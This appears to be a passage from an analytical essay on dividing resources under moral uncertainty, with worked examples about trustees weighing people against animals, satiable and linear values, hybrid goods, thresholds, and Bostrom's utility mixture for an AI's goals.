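Real values level off gradually, but this changes the result little. Let B's score be 1 − e^(−y/s), where y is the number of units B receives and a smaller s makes the score level off sooner. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, B gets a share whenever s is below 66.7. If s is 10, the best share is 19 units, which gives B a score of 0.85. If s is 1, the best share is 4.2 units, which gives B a score of 0.985. The fewer units a value needs, the closer the trustees should bring it to full satisfaction.

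If A is satiable too, the trustees may be able to satisfy both hypotheses. When 60 units satisfy A and 30 satisfy B, they can do so whatever their credences. If A needs 80 units and B needs 30, they can't satisfy both, and they should first give units to the hypothesis with the higher credence per unit needed. That is B, at 0.4/30 against 0.6/80, so B gets 30 units and A gets the remaining 70.

### What full satisfaction is worth

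The limit of 66.7 depends heavily on the 0-to-1 scale. On that scale, satisfying B completely, if B is true, is worth as much as giving all 100 units to people, if A is true. More generally, suppose satisfying B is worth as much as spending S units on A. The trustees should then satisfy B first if 0.4 × S/T is more than 0.6, or T < S/1.5. The limit is 66.7 when S is 100 and 6.7 when S is 10.

Suppose instead that the first unit is equally valuable under both hypotheses. Then S equals T, the condition becomes T < T/1.5, and no value of T meets it. B gets nothing even if a tenth of a unit would satisfy it completely. Only the credences matter on this scale, so B would get its T units first if the trustees thought it more likely than A.

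The right scale depends on why B is satiable. B might be the view that a given amount of suffering matters equally in any animal, with T small because the trustees can reach only a few animals. Then each opportunity to help an animal is as valuable as a similar opportunity to help a person, but the trustees run out of them, so the equal-first-unit scale fits. If B is instead the view that closing the industry matters as much as everything the trustees could do for people, and closing it happens to be cheap, the 0-to-1 scale fits. The statement "B is satisfied by 1 unit" is consistent with both views, but they lead to opposite decisions at a credence of 0.4.

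### Three views of the future

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to make the long-run future go well, works through a larger version of the problem. It divides credence equally between three utilitarian views. Value is unbounded in both directions on the first, bounded in both on the second, and bounded only above on the third. The essay scores four futures on each view, fixing extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Its "common-sense utopia" is a happy and free society of a hundred billion people, mostly confined to our solar system.

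| View | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Upper and lower limits | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

On this scale, common-sense utopia scores 0.53 on average, although on one of the views it is barely better than extinction. Forethought then compares two plans. A safety-focused plan gives a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An upside-focused plan gives a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible future.

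The next table shows scores for both plans, treating a near-best future as the best feasible one and a terrible future as the worst. Each row uses a different common scale, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| What the views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The difference between the worst and the best future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
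| The difference between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise judgements | 167 | 1,667 |

On the first scale, the view without a lower limit dominates, because a 10 per cent chance of −10,000 outweighs everything else. The next two scales reduce that view's values until its worst case is at most about twice as bad as the worst case on either of the others. The last row uses a method that Forethought builds from judgements about pairs of views. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit both treat suffering linearly, so the method assumes that suffering is equally bad on both. The two bounded views have the same upper limit, so the method assumes that good futures are equally good on both. Together, these assumptions make the best future worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others, so the unbounded view decides almost everything.

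Forethought rejects scales that depend on the best and worst feasible futures. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe people could ever affect was over a billion times larger than previously thought. On such a scale, anyone who learned this would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence on any given choice by a factor of more than a billion, which Forethought finds absurd.

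The trustees' 0-to-1 scale has the same defect. Suppose that 80 units satisfy B, so that B gets nothing out of a budget of 100. If a donor doubles the budget, each unit given to A adds only 1/200 to A's score, the limit on T rises to 133, and B gets its full 80 units. The donation is no evidence about how much people matter compared with animals, yet on this scale it halves the value of a unit spent on people. Trustees who fixed S before the donation arrived would still give B nothing.

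Forethought finds it more plausible to equalize the variance of the views' scores over some probability distribution of futures. This makes the two plans nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. The result depends heavily on the distribution, however. If the trustees treat every split of their 100 units as equally likely and 1 unit satisfies B, then B's score is almost always 1 and varies very little, so equalizing the variances gives B about five times the weight it has on the 0-to-1 scale. In Forethought's example the unbounded view gains weight instead, presumably because it rates nearly all futures close to zero.

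A Forethought essay tentatively concludes that unbounded views should count for more than bounded ones, at least in choices between futures better than extinction. The essay also notes an objection. On an unbounded view, the most important possible worlds are those where people could create far more value than they can in this one. If the view's influence had to be rationed across all possible worlds, very little would go to this one. The objection assumes that a view can save up influence, much as in bargaining between hypotheses, which the weighted sum does not involve.

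### Bostrom's utility mixture

Bostrom asked how to give a superintelligent AI good goals when nobody knows how to write them down. He starts from a parallel problem about beliefs. A designer who is unsure which prior probabilities an AI should start with can blend several candidates. The blend gives the best candidate less weight than it would have alone, but makes the AI less likely to start out treating some important truth as impossible. A capable reasoner can recover from a prior that is somewhat too low, but not from a prior of zero.

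He proposes doing the same with goals and calls the result a "utility mixture". He argues that, to the extent that human values are satiable and the AI controls astronomical resources, giving those values some weight may matter more than giving everything else none. Suppose that developers have ten candidate goals, exactly one of which captures what people want, and that a ten-thousandth of the available resources would satisfy it. If they pick a candidate at random, people have a 10 per cent chance of getting what they want. If they instead score each goal from 0 to 1 and add the scores with a weight of 0.1 each, the AI will satisfy the right goal first as long as that takes less than a ninth of the resources. This holds even if the same use of resources serves all nine of the other goals, in which case a linear goal with a minority weight would get nothing.

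This works only under several conditions. Bostrom warns developers against adding any candidate that might contain something evil, since the mixture would pursue that too. If the other candidates are at worst neutral, he thinks including them would lose only a fraction of what the future could have been worth. The right goal also has to be on the list, and a share of the resources satisfies people only if they do not mind what happens to the rest. He sees a weaker case for insatiable goals, partly because one structure might serve two goals at once.

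His formula for the mixture is not a weighted sum. Leaving out a tiny extra term, and assuming that the main goal U₁ is not negative, it is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂),

where U₂ is a bounded goal that runs from 0 to 1 and γ sets its importance. Fully satisfying U₂ raises the total by the same percentage however large U₁ is. With a plain sum, a main goal that counted paperclips by the trillion could make a bounded goal irrelevant. Multiplying avoids the need for an exchange rate, but it violates Harsanyi's condition of Pareto indifference. Take γ = 0.1 and compare two coin flips. One gives either U₁ = 100 and U₂ = 1 or zero on both. The other gives either U₁ = 100 and U₂ = 0 or U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Both have the same expected score on each goal, but the formula values the first at 55 and the second at 50.

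Bostrom illustrates the formula with an AI that ends up maximizing paperclips by mistake and controls 10¹¹ galaxies. Its U₂ is the fraction of distant alien AIs that build a "cookie", a small object that takes very few resources to make. He hopes this will lead to acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate do things for each other because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Some of the aliens may care about the species that built the AI, and they could ask it to look after us.

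Bostrom's figure of 10⁹ for the most galaxies the AI should give up is ten times too high. With γ = 0.1, raising U₂ by one percentage point raises the total by 0.1 × 0.01, or a thousandth, so the AI should give up at most about a thousandth of its galaxies, which is 10⁸. A figure of 10⁹ would require γ = 1. Bostrom then supposes that the aliens capture 1 per cent of the gains, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1 per cent of the influence within that group. This gives humanity a thousand galaxies, or 100 after the correction. The error makes little difference if one galaxy would nearly satisfy us, but if human values are linear, 100 galaxies are worth a billionth of what was possible.

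Bostrom also noticed that a bounded goal has little influence if the agent can move it along only a tiny part of its range. Suppose that U₂ were the fraction of all Hubble volumes (regions about the size of the observable universe) that contain a cookie, and that only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence. Trade could then change U₂ by at most 10⁻²⁰⁰, so the AI would ignore U₂. Counting the fraction of superintelligences instead solves this, but it gives alien AIs a reason to copy themselves, so he would count only those that arose independently.

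### How small a share can be enough

Haggstrom (2014) quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about an AI that wants to fill the accessible universe with whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggests letting the AI have everything except the Milky Way. It would still have a hundred billion galaxies, and people would have one where they could build civilizations lasting billions of years.

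Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being, and giving 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. The third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as possible for a total utilitarian. They think it may also be at least 90 per cent as good as possible from an ordinary human perspective, since the economy would be so much larger. On the 0-to-1 scale, these figures make the compromise better than both extremes for anyone whose credence in the human perspective is between about one in 9,000 and 91 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom recommend it partly as a hedge against moral error. They think the greater difficulty is making sure that neither side later tramples the other.

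Economic growth can make it easier for policy to satisfy values that are given little weight. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of its output would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. They also describe a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about farm animals. When GDP is low, the planner allows factory farming. When GDP is extremely high, they argue, it hardly matters how much the planner cares about animals, as long as it is "at least a tiny little bit".

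That conclusion holds only if the planner's main value has diminishing returns. Suppose that protecting the animals requires giving up 1 unit of consumption and is worth 0.01. If the planner values x units of consumption at √x, giving up a unit loses less than 0.01 in value once consumption passes about 2,500 units, and the planner then protects the animals. If the value of consumption is linear, with each unit worth 1, the planner never protects them, however rich the society becomes.

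### Satiable at first, linear afterwards

Many people probably have both kinds of value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models a person who spends money on three things. "Basics" such as food and shelter have diminishing returns. "Self-sims", simulations of that person, have linear value. "Consensium" is a good that everyone values, also linearly, but only slightly. If x, y and g are the dollars spent on each, the person's utility is

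√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

The marginal value of basics is 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar spent on self-sims, when x reaches 400. A sole decision-maker with $100 trillion should therefore spend $400 on basics and the rest on self-sims. Consensium gets nothing, because a dollar spent on self-sims is worth five billion times as much. Someone with $300 should spend all of it on basics, and someone with $500 should spend 80 per cent on them. The same person's values would therefore look clearly concave when they were poor and almost linear when they were rich.

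How much the satiable part gets depends on the best alternative use of the money. In another of Forethought's scenarios, ten billion people have $10,000 each and agree to fund consensium together. Each dollar a person contributes brings ten billion dollars of spending on consensium, which gives that person 0.05 utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on self-sims. So each person spends only $100 on basics and the other $9,900 on consensium. Forethought expects linear values to determine most spending by very rich people, because such people "quickly saturate" their other values, though it is very unsure what preferences people will have.

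Trustees who believe their hypotheses have this mixed shape should satisfy the satiable parts first, then give everything that remains to the linear part with the highest product of credence and value per unit. Suppose that animals have urgent needs that 5 units would meet, that these needs are important enough to come first, and that every further unit is worth as much under B as any unit is under A. With a budget of 10 units, the best allocation is 5 to A and 5 to B. With 100 units it is 95 to A and 5 to B, and with 100,000 it is 99,995 to A and 5 to B. If B is true, the urgent needs are met in every case, but with the largest budget the trustees have missed nearly all the good they could have done.

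## Actions that serve several hypotheses at once

In every case so far, each unit of spending has helped either people or animals, but not both. Under that restriction, the trustees split their budget only if at least one hypothesis had diminishing returns. But a project that serves both causes, such as vaccinating livestock against a disease that also kills people, can produce a compromise even when both hypotheses are linear.

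### The Pareto frontier

We can plot each action available to the trustees as a point, with its score on A on the horizontal axis and its score on B on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the upper-right edge of these points.

If both hypotheses are linear and need separate spending, the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0), where all spending goes to A, to (0, 1), where it all goes to B. If both have the square-root form, the squares of the two scores add up to 1, so the frontier is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. If both are convex, the frontier between these points curves towards the origin.

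All points with the same mixture utility c lie on the line 0.6a + 0.4b = c. Raising c slides this line outwards without tilting it, and the trustees should choose the last achievable point it touches. On the straight frontier that is (1, 0), because the line is steeper than the frontier. On the quarter circle it is about (0.83, 0.55), the 69/31 split from earlier. On the dented frontier it is a corner again.

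A weighted sum never selects a point inside a dent in the frontier, whatever the weights. If D is such a point, the straight segment between two other possible points, P and Q, passes outside it, so some point R on that segment beats D on both hypotheses. R's mixture utility is an average of P's and Q's, so either P or Q does at least as well as R and therefore better than D. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing jobs for drones, gives a version of this proof. It also reports that dents occur in its scheduling problem, partly because some of the choices are all-or-nothing.

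*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) has a dented curve for two costs, which becomes b = 0.5(1 − a) + 0.5(1 − a)² when rewritten for scores. One middle point scores 0.5 on A and 0.375 on B. No other point on the curve beats it on both hypotheses, yet its mixture utility is 0.45, against 0.6 for the corner at a = 1. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), weighted sums are problematic when the frontier's shape isn't known in advance because they tend to pick extremes, and other formulas can reach every point on the frontier. That matters to an engineer who wants to see every reasonable design, but the trustees only want the best option by their own credences, which is never a point in a dent.

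If the hypotheses are linear, the trustees can divide the money freely, and each project has constant returns, the frontier cannot have a dent. The trustees can reach every point on the line segment between two projects by dividing the money between them, so the frontier is either straight or bulges outward.

### When a hybrid good wins

Suppose the vaccination project would score h on both hypotheses if it received the whole budget. Its mixture utility is 0.6h + 0.4h = h. Backing A scores 0.6, so the trustees should choose vaccination if h is above 0.6. For other credences, vaccination is the better choice if h exceeds the larger credence.

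If h is 0.7, all 100 units should go to vaccination, because mixing in direct spending on people would average 0.7 with 0.6. The trustees still fund only one option, as they always do with linear hypotheses, but that option now has value under both hypotheses.

If h is 0.55, vaccination is better on both hypotheses than an even split of the money, so the frontier bulges outward. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the trustees should still back A because the bulge is too shallow, but with credences of 0.52 and 0.48 they should choose vaccination. If h is below 0.5, vaccination is worse on both hypotheses than an even split, and no credences would justify it.

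The threshold falls as the number of hypotheses rises. With ten equally likely hypotheses, a project that scores the same on all of them only needs to score above 0.1.

### Squares, ducks and staples

Armstrong's left/right robot has a credence of 50.1 per cent that only turns in the left square count. He adds two squares to its world. The first earns 0.7 points a turn if the left hypothesis is true and 0.5 if the right one is, and the second earns 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The robot should stay in the first new square, which has an expected score of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.600 a turn, compared with 0.501 for the original left square.

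| Credence in the left hypothesis | Best square | Score if left is true | Score if right is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.625 | Original left | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | Shared, leaning left | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | Shared, leaning right | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Below 0.375 | Original right | 0 | 1 |

A small error in the credences near one half now changes each score by 0.2 instead of 1. Maximizing the weighted sum and adopting the likeliest hypothesis as the goal were equivalent in the original world, but they differ here. A robot that adopted the likeliest hypothesis would ignore the shared squares and stay on the left. Armstrong recommends the weighted sum for this reason.

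In another version of the world, each extra square earns points if one hypothesis is true and loses points if the other is. The first earns 1.5 points if the left hypothesis is true and −0.1 if the right one is, and the second does the reverse. With 50.1 per cent credence in the left hypothesis, the robot goes to the first square, for an expected 0.702 points. This choice gains half a point if the left hypothesis is true and loses a tenth of a point if the right one is, and the robot would still make it if the loss were almost half a point.

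Armstrong notes that the right hypothesis would have agreed to this policy before the credences were known. Its even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7, which is better than the 0.6 that the shared squares give on the same terms. The antagonistic squares are still worrying because the whole outcome again depends on which hypothesis is slightly ahead, and the loser ends up below zero. Armstrong thinks this matters most if some possible futures are worse than extinction.

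In an example from Bostrom, the value of the world is proportional to the number of duck-like things in it, but we do not know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If an AI picks one of these hypotheses at random and optimizes for it, the world is equally likely to be as good as possible or worthless. An AI that values both properties might instead find a structure that walks and quacks fairly efficiently. If that structure is 80 per cent as efficient under each hypothesis as the best structure for that hypothesis alone, the world is certain to be 80 per cent as good as it could be.

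Bostrom adds that the result would probably contain no ducks. Mixing candidate definitions does not correct their flaws, so designers should first define what they value as well as they can and then mix the leading candidates. He would prefer to give the AI the goal of whatever "duck-like" really means, so that it had a reason to find out. He regards the mixture as a fallback if that proves too difficult.

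Demski was less hopeful about such hybrids. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he imagined an AI with 50 per cent credence that paperclips are valuable and 50 per cent that staples are. It might invent a "stapleclip" that counts as both, but this would need the critical features of each, so the smallest stapleclip may be much larger than the smallest paperclip or staple. In that case, Demski wrote, the AI will gamble and fill the universe with whichever is most efficient.

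Suppose a paperclip and a staple need the same amount of wire, and a stapleclip needs s times as much. The stapleclip then scores 1/s on each hypothesis, so at even credences it beats making only one of the two objects whenever s is below 2. A separate paperclip and staple together use twice the wire of one object, so merging them is worthwhile if it saves any wire. Demski's gamble is therefore right at even credences only if the hybrid needs more wire than the two separate objects. His argument is much stronger with uneven credences, because the stapleclip wins only if s is below 1.67 when one hypothesis has a credence of 0.6, and below 1.11 at 0.9.

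### Compromise between opponents

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies similar arithmetic to groups. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of controlling the future completely and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50. Tomasik suggests that the welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals do not depend on. They would keep some of every species and supply lifelike robots or simulations that do not suffer. If the ecologists consider this about 60 per cent as good as winning, each side gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

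A single agent with equal credence in the two views should also prefer the compromise. If its credences are 0.6 and 0.4, the compromise is only as good as backing the likelier view, just as a group with a 60 per cent chance of victory would be indifferent between 60 points and a fight. Groups could then bargain for a different point on the frontier, but an agent that adds up weighted utilities does not bargain.

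Part of the gain in this example comes from diminishing returns, since each side satisfies its most important concerns first. Tomasik also quotes a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that works with linear values. Charities for and against gun control could cut their spending by the same amount and give the money to a cause they both support, such as relieving poverty in developing countries. Their campaigns would be as evenly matched as before, and some poor people would be better off.

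Someone who is unsure about gun control has the same reason to choose the shared cause. Suppose that a campaign for gun control scores 1 on hypothesis A and −1 on B, while a campaign against it has the reverse scores. With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, the campaign for gun control has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so poverty relief is the better choice if it scores above 0.2 on both hypotheses. Opposition between hypotheses can therefore favour a compromise, provided that the action favoured by one hypothesis does about as much harm on the other as it does good on the first. In Armstrong's antagonistic squares, the harm was only a fifteenth of the gain.

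Tomasik suggests several reasons why charities have not taken up Ord's idea, including that each side may overrate its own effectiveness and that donors may want to show which side they are on. These obstacles do not affect an individual who doubts both positions and can give elsewhere.

### How common are good hybrids?

In the standing example, "only people matter" and "only animals matter" are not opposites, yet the frontier is straight because the two causes need the same money. Tomasik therefore goes too far in expecting a bulging frontier whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites. Armstrong's claim is more modest. When a reviewer of his post worried that limited resources would put the hypotheses in conflict, he replied that competition for resources often leaves room for mutual gains, as it does in most of the economy. He sees the serious problem as views with opposite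 goals, such as creating as many flourishing lives as possible and minimizing suffering.

Overlap is most likely when the hypotheses are rough versions of the same idea. One commenter on Demski's post considered an AI that splits its credence evenly between maximizing endorphins, the brain's natural painkillers, and maximizing something closer to real life satisfaction. Satisfied people also have plenty of endorphins, so creating such people might score fairly well on both. The commenter conceded that this AI would probably still produce a great many drugged rats, because the endorphin goal was so badly wrong. Under the rule, satisfied people are a poor hybrid if a rat can make endorphins with far fewer resources.

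Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, 2025) calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use of them on one view is nearly worthless on the other. For example, a society of very blissful and very wise beings might satisfy both a view that values only bliss and one that mainly values wisdom. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many pairs of views are resource-compatible, but they doubt that pairs of linear views often are. If the most efficient way to produce value is highly specific on each view, then no single use of resources is likely to come close to the best on both.

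They become more doubtful about hybrid actions as the power to optimize grows. Today, someone who thinks well-being is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what one wants can both support better health care. With advanced technology, the life with the most pleasure might be an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy. Suppose a health programme is worth 10 on either view. If the best specialized alternative is worth 11, the programme scores 10/11, or about 0.91, which makes it an excellent hybrid. If the alternative is worth 1,000, the programme scores only 0.01.

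Similar views are not necessarily easier to combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which deity deserves it, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. No act of worship can serve both deities, so Annie and Bob have little to gain from cooperating. Annie and Claudia might gain more, for instance by building a temple in a nature reserve.

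Views can also be compatible because they value different resources. Suppose the trustees' 100 units consist of 50 units of money and 50 of land. If people matter, a unit of money is worth 0.015 and a unit of land 0.005. If animals matter, the values are reversed. Giving the money to people and the land to animals scores 0.75 on both hypotheses, although both are linear and neither asset serves two purposes. The usual rule for linear hypotheses applies to each resource separately. Will MacAskill gives a cosmic example in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians settle distant galaxies. He thinks mutually beneficial trade is much less likely once every group values all resources linearly.

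Even a perfect hybrid has a limited effect when there are few hypotheses. Forethought's essay on moral public goods describes two people who each control a galaxy. One values pleasure and the other freedom, both linearly. If they find a society that is 99.999 per cent as good as possible on both views and build it in both galaxies, each gets almost twice as much value as before, which is the most they can gain. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for a hundred value systems, which Forethought does not expect to exist in most cases. The trustees can gain even less, since a perfect hybrid would raise their score from 0.6 to 1, an increase of two-thirds.

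Forethought sees more promise in goods that many people value slightly, such as consensium. The rule for hybrids also favours such goods. Suppose an agent has a million equally likely hypotheses, and on each of them the same good is worth a thousandth as much as the best good. That good scores 0.001 on every hypothesis, which is a thousand times the credence in any one of them.

If the common good has no value under one in a hundred of those hypotheses, and one of these is true, the agent scores 0. But backing a single hypothesis would almost certainly have missed the true one too, so the agent gives up very little by choosing the common good.

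## Thresholds, increasing returns and goods that need each other

Every compromise so far has had some value under each hypothesis, but some compromises have none. Half the money for a bridge may buy only an unfinished bridge that nobody can cross. Trustees who split their budget between two such projects can end up with nothing of value under either hypothesis.

### Increasing returns

If both hypotheses are convex, the trustees should always choose a corner. On the 0-to-1 scale, a convex curve starts at 0, ends at 1 and lies below the straight line between those points, so x units score at most x/100. No split can therefore have a higher mixture utility than it would if both hypotheses were linear, and in the linear case the maximum is 0.6. Giving A the whole budget reaches 0.6 whatever the shape of the curve. A compromise therefore loses more than it does with linear hypotheses. The 60/40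 split has a mixture utility of 0.52 if both hypotheses are linear, but only 0.28 if both have the squared form from the first section.

The best allocation can still be a split when only one hypothesis is convex. If A has the squared form and B the square-root form, the best split gives 97 to A and 3 to B, with a mixture utility of 0.63. But the best allocation never gives money to two hypotheses that both have increasing returns at the amounts they receive. If it did, shifting money in one direction or the other would raise the mixture utility, because each further unit shifted would add more under one hypothesis and take away less under the other.

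Forethought considers views that are convex in resources very implausible. Someone who held such a view would accept a high probability of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster, because they would value the last resources most. Increasing returns more often come from the way money turns into results. Suppose both hypotheses are linear in results, but each cause needs 30 units for staff and offices before it can help anyone. A cause that receives x units then scores (x − 30)/70, or 0 if x is below 30. The 60/40 split scores 0.43 on A and 0.14 on B, for a mixture utility of 0.31, about half of what funding A alone would give.

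### Thresholds

In the extreme case, a hypothesis scores 0 below a threshold number of units and 1 at or above it. If the threshold is 70 units for each hypothesis, the 60/40 split scores 0 on both, while backing A has a mixture utility of 0.6. If the threshold is only 40 units, the same split scores 1 on both.

| Units each hypothesis needs | What the 60/40 split satisfies | Its mixture utility | Best allocation | Its mixture utility |
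|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Both | 1 | Any with at least 40 for each | 1 |
| 50 | A only | 0.6 | 50/50 | 1 |
| 55 | A only | 0.6 | At least 55 for A | 0.6 |
| 70 | Neither | 0 | At least 70 for A | 0.6 |

The hypotheses may also need different amounts. If A needs 70 units and B needs 30, the 60/40 split satisfies only B, the less likely hypothesis, although a 70/30 split would satisfy both. When the budget cannot cover both thresholds, any split leaves at least one hypothesis with no chance of full success, whereas a lottery for the whole budget gives each hypothesis a chance.

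Trustees seldom know exactly where a threshold lies, and their uncertainty makes expected utility rise gradually with spending instead of jumping at one point. If they think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, then x units have an x per cent chance of being enough. Expected utility under the hypothesis is then linear in spending, and the whole budget goes to A. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50, then 50 units are certain to be enough, and an even split satisfies both hypotheses. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100, the first 50 units achieve nothing and 60 units have only a 20 per cent chance of success, so the 60/40 split has a mixture utility of 0.12.

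### Where worthless splits come from

An agent that maximizes the mixture utility will never choose the 60/40 split when each hypothesis needs 70 units, because that split has a mixture utility of 0 and backing A has 0.6. It will also reject any other option that scores 0 on every hypothesis, provided that some option has a positive mixture utility. An agent that chooses a worthless compromise has either followed a different rule or started from the wrong utility functions.

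One such rule is to divide donations in proportion to credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this attractive and note that some large donors seem to do it, but they also describe a case in which it wastes all the money. Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, on which extra happy people make the world better, and to anti-natalism, on which it is better not to create people. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. The scores for spending everything on one of them are as follows.

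| Use of Jane's savings | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility treatment | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception | −10 | 10 |
| Half on each of those | 0 | 0 |
| Bed nets | 3 | 3 |

Both views are linear here, with no threshold, but the two halves of the money cancel out. Bed nets have the highest weighted sum for any credences between 0.35 and 0.65. Without the bed nets, every option in the table would have an expected score of 0 at even credences, so even a maximizer would be indifferent between the worthless split and the other options.

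Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that if each view has a representative who controls half the money, the representatives need to be able to make a deal, even if they know each other's plans. If the anti-natalist representative funds contraception, the utilitarian one gets a total of 0 from funding fertility treatment and −3.5 from funding bed nets. If the anti-natalist funds bed nets, the utilitarian gets 6.5 from fertility treatment and 3 from bed nets. Fertility treatment is better in both cases, so the utilitarian funds it. The anti-natalist reasons the same way and funds contraception, and all the money is wasted. A single agent who compares whole outcomes avoids the problem without bargaining.

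People can also go wrong by averaging targets instead of utilities. Suppose a charity can afford one well and is unsure which of two villages, 10 kilometres apart, has the stronger claim to it. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted average of the two ideal sites is 4 kilometres from the first village and 6 from the second. If nobody will walk more than 3 kilometres for water, a well there would be useless. The proportional allocation averages targets in the same way. The ideal number of units for people is 100 if A is true and 0 if B is true, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

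Averaging the targets is correct if the loss under each hypothesis grows with the square of the distance from its target. The trustees would then minimize 0.6 × (100 − x)² + 0.4 × x², which gives x = 60. If the loss grows in proportion to the distance, they should choose the more likely target, as they do with linear hypotheses. If a result has value only when it is on or near the target, they should choose one target or the other, and the midpoint may be the worst choice.

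A maximizer can still choose a worthless split if it mistakes a threshold for diminishing returns. Trustees who believe that both hypotheses have the square-root form will divide their money 69 to 31 and expect a mixture utility of 0.72. If each hypothesis really needs 70 units, they get 0. Giving the whole budget to the more probable hypothesis is much safer against this error, because the mixture utility is then 0.6 whatever the shape of the curves between zero and the whole budget.

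Trustees who suspect a threshold can include that possibility in the utilities they average, so they do not have to move to the corner. A 70/30 split has a mixture utility of 0.72 if the utilities are square roots and 0.6 if they have thresholds. Even a small probability of thresholds justifies moving that last unit to A.

### Goods that need each other

Armstrong's example of a universe with plenty of friendship and no fun suggests that some goods are valuable only in combination. Even an agent who is certain of such a hypothesis can have reason to choose a mixture of goods.

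Suppose the trustees can spend their money on developing a vaccine and on clinics. If people matter, a vaccine is useless without clinics and clinics are useless without a vaccine, so the value is 4vc, where v and c are the shares of the budget that go to each. The 4 makes the highest possible score 1. If animals matter, only the vaccine counts, because farmers can inject their own livestock, so the value is v. Since c = 1 − v, the mixture utility is

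0.6 × 4v(1 − v) + 0.4v = 2.8v − 2.4v²,

which is highest when v is about 0.58. The trustees should spend 58 units on the vaccine and 42 on clinics, which scores 0.97 on A and 0.58 on B. The mixture utility is 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the even split that is best for A and 0.40 for spending everything on the vaccine.

Most of this compromise comes from A, since the best split under A alone would be 50 units each. The credence in B shifts only 8 units to the vaccine. Uncertainty matters more when A is the less likely hypothesis. With a credence of p in A, moving the first small share of money from the vaccine to clinics gains 4p per unit of share and loses 1 − p, so clinics get something whenever p is above 0.2. With a credence of 0.3 in A, the best split is 79 units for the vaccine and 21 for clinics, which still scores 0.66 on A.

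The result is very different if each hypothesis has its own pair of goods. Suppose helping people takes a vaccine and clinics, and helping animals takes a different vaccine and veterinary stations. If x units go to one hypothesis, split evenly between its two goods, it scores 4 × (x/200)² = (x/100)². This is the squared form again, so the trustees should spend 50 units on the human vaccine, 50 on clinics and nothing on animals. That allocation has a mixture utility of 0.6, compared with 0.28 for the 60/40 split between the hypotheses.

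Complementary goods don't always have increasing returns. Left and right shoes are useless separately, but doubling the number of both only doubles the number of pairs. If two hypotheses each needed a different pair of goods like this, both would be linear, and the trustees would still spend all the money on one hypothesis. If doubling both goods less than doubled the value, the hypotheses would be concave and a split could be best. Complementarity determines how to divide money among a hypothesis's goods, but the division between hypotheses depends on how value grows when all of a hypothesis's goods increase together.

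### Value as a product of factors

Forethought suggests that the value of the future may be a product of many fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the best, and so could one of diverse, happy beings engineered to be drones. In Forethought's numerical example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78 but their product is about 0.02. Raising the third factor to 0.9 would raise the product to 0.64, whereas raising the first to 1 would barely change it.

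If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its average score is 0.5, and the average product halves with each added factor. With five factors the average product is about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9 per cent of the others scores only 0.48.

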